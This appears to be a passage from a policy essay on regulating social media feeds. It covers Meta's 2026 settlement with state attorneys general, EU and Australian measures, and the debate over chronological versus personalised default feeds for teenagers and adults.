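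An option also has little value if it doesn't last, because a user who has to keep making the same choice will eventually forget. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed when they reopened its apps or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal.

The EU's guidance on minors goes further than the option by addressing how feeds are personalised. It advises platforms to base recommendations more on what young people say they want than on their clicks and viewing time, and to let them reset their recommendations completely. The guidance is not binding, but the European Commission uses it to judge whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

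A more basic objection is that choosing between two feeds gives users no say in what either is for. Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, argue that the largest platforms now perform a public function, because they affect who gets heard and what people learn about politics, work and each other. They conclude that citizens, not just companies, should help decide what the algorithms optimise, guided by two values from the philosopher Iris Marion Young: self-development, which includes learning and using satisfying skills, and self-determination.

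This would let people ask for things that no individual setting can provide, such as less hostile public debate. But Naudts and colleagues leave enforcement, the difficult part, for later work. Citizens disagree about what a feed should promote, and a majority could choose aims that suit it but harm a minority. A separate option at least lets each user leave a feed that others have designed.

Australia's plan would change the default itself. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that other governments may treat the plan as a test of whether the change works. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, so the new default would mainly affect older teenagers and adults.

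The New York and California laws also change the default, but they give the choice to parents, so a 16-year-old who wants a personalised feed needs a parent's consent. From January 2027, California's law will also require platforms to work out which users are minors. This raises the adolescents' dilemma again, because they want age checks but don't want to hand over a passport.

### What Meta agreed with the states

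Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general ended the states' trial and involves payments of up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement limits time spent on the platform by default but leaves personalised ranking on unless someone changes the setting.

Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). They can also choose a non-personalised feed, which EPIC, a privacy group, describes as chronological. EPIC adds that teenagers can switch off autoplay. Parents can make either option the default for their child.

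The two-hour limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, even if teenagers use Instagram more than adults do, because Instagram's internal milestones put average use in 2026 at 46 minutes a day across all users. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Meta (2026) has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that the protections will work only if they do. Meta has a commercial interest in this, since it doesn't want to lose teenagers to its rivals. But its argument is also sound, because many of the Utrecht students said they would move to another app when a timer ran out.

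Meta must also stop showing like counts to under-18s, so none of them has to give up a status that friends keep.

EPIC points out that most of the agreement's terms match duties that a growing number of states already impose, and that many overlap with features Meta says it has. For example, Facebook users of any age can already open a chronological feed of accounts they follow. The agreement adds an independent auditor for five years and lets parents set the feed.

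David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt that the agreement is bad for teenagers. All users, including adults, would undergo age estimation, and Meta would have to collect and keep more information about teenagers. Parents could loosen the limits only through tools that also reveal a great deal about their child's contacts and use of the apps. Greene also fears that rules on "age inappropriate content" will remove information about sexuality and reproductive health. Such removals could include the kind of content valued by the trans 18-year-old in the UK, which showed him that there were others like him.

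These objections are strongest for teenagers whose parents are hostile or controlling. A parent who wants to know what a child reads could refuse to lift a limit until the child tells them. For a 13-year-old with sensible parents, the arrangement may work well, because a parent rather than a tired child decides whether to allow another hour.

The agreement covers every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas reached its own deal with Meta, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The multistate agreement does not end the lawsuits by school districts or by individuals who say the apps injured them, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The California Attorney General announced the agreement on 26 August as a proposal that still needed court approval, while PPC Land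 says the court entered the judgment that day.

### The argument over defaults

The main case for changing defaults is that many people never change a setting, even when they would like the result. In YouGov's January 2025 poll, 51 per cent of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 24 per cent an algorithmic one, so about two thirds of those with a preference would use the chronological feed if they acted on it. X's users are not typical Americans, but the share using the chronological feed in Gauthier and colleagues' trial was far lower, at 24 per cent. Many may not have known about the option or bothered with it, and others may have tried it and found it dull.

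The same reasoning can support an algorithmic default, depending on who the users are. The table uses the 2025 poll to estimate how many in every 100 people would be left with the feed they didn't want if only one in three of those who prefer the non-default feed ever switched.

| Group | Algorithmic default | Chronological default |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 34 | 16 |
| Adults under 30 | 20 | 34 |

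A chronological default would halve the number of dissatisfied adults overall but raise the number among under-30s by more than half. No comparable poll covers under-18s. If under-18s resemble young adults, lawmakers would have to justify a chronological default for them with evidence that it reduces harm, rather than by saying that under-18s want it.

Opponents of such defaults point to the benefits of personalisation. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, argues that personalisation may be especially valuable to young people because it can match educational material to their level and show them content suited to their age. It recommends different measures for different risks instead of one rule for all personalisation. Its argument is easier to accept for a student who learns from strangers' physics videos than for one whose feed has filled with diet videos through the same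 personalisation.

Algorithms also protect people, which R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) counts as one of their two main purposes, along with helping users find relevant information. A strictly chronological feed can't demote anything. If a student's friend reposts ten diet videos in an evening, they will all appear near the top, and the student can only mute or unfollow the friend. A law could avoid this by allowing platforms to keep their safety rules in the chronological feed.

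Platforms also argue that users don't really want what they ask for. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement falls when people get a chronological feed, whatever users tell pollsters. He replies that less scrolling might be good. The fall in engagement can't show whether users want a chronological feed, because people also use a feed less when it is easier to leave.

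Changing what a personalised feed learns from may be a better default than removing personalisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* argues that requiring platforms to offer a feed without personal data doesn't give users what they want, and that the law should require more detailed controls. Detailed controls alone wouldn't help people who never open them, but the EU's guidance on minors suggests how a default could. A platform could ask the student for a few topics when she joins, then give her answers priority over her viewing time until she changes them. She would keep the physics explainer, and three nights of diet videos would count for less. The feed would probably miss some interests that she, like the news app's users, didn't think to list.

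Governments that change a default could learn much more by doing it in stages. If Australia switched everyone at once and few people opted back in to the algorithm, the rest might like the new feed or might not have noticed the setting. A platform could instead randomly assign half of its new users to each default. Suppose that after three months 60 per cent of those who started with the algorithm still used it, while 20 per cent of those who started with the chronological feed had switched to it. Roughly 20 per cent of people would then want the algorithm whatever the default, 40 per cent would want the chronological feed, and 40 per cent would keep whichever feed they were given.
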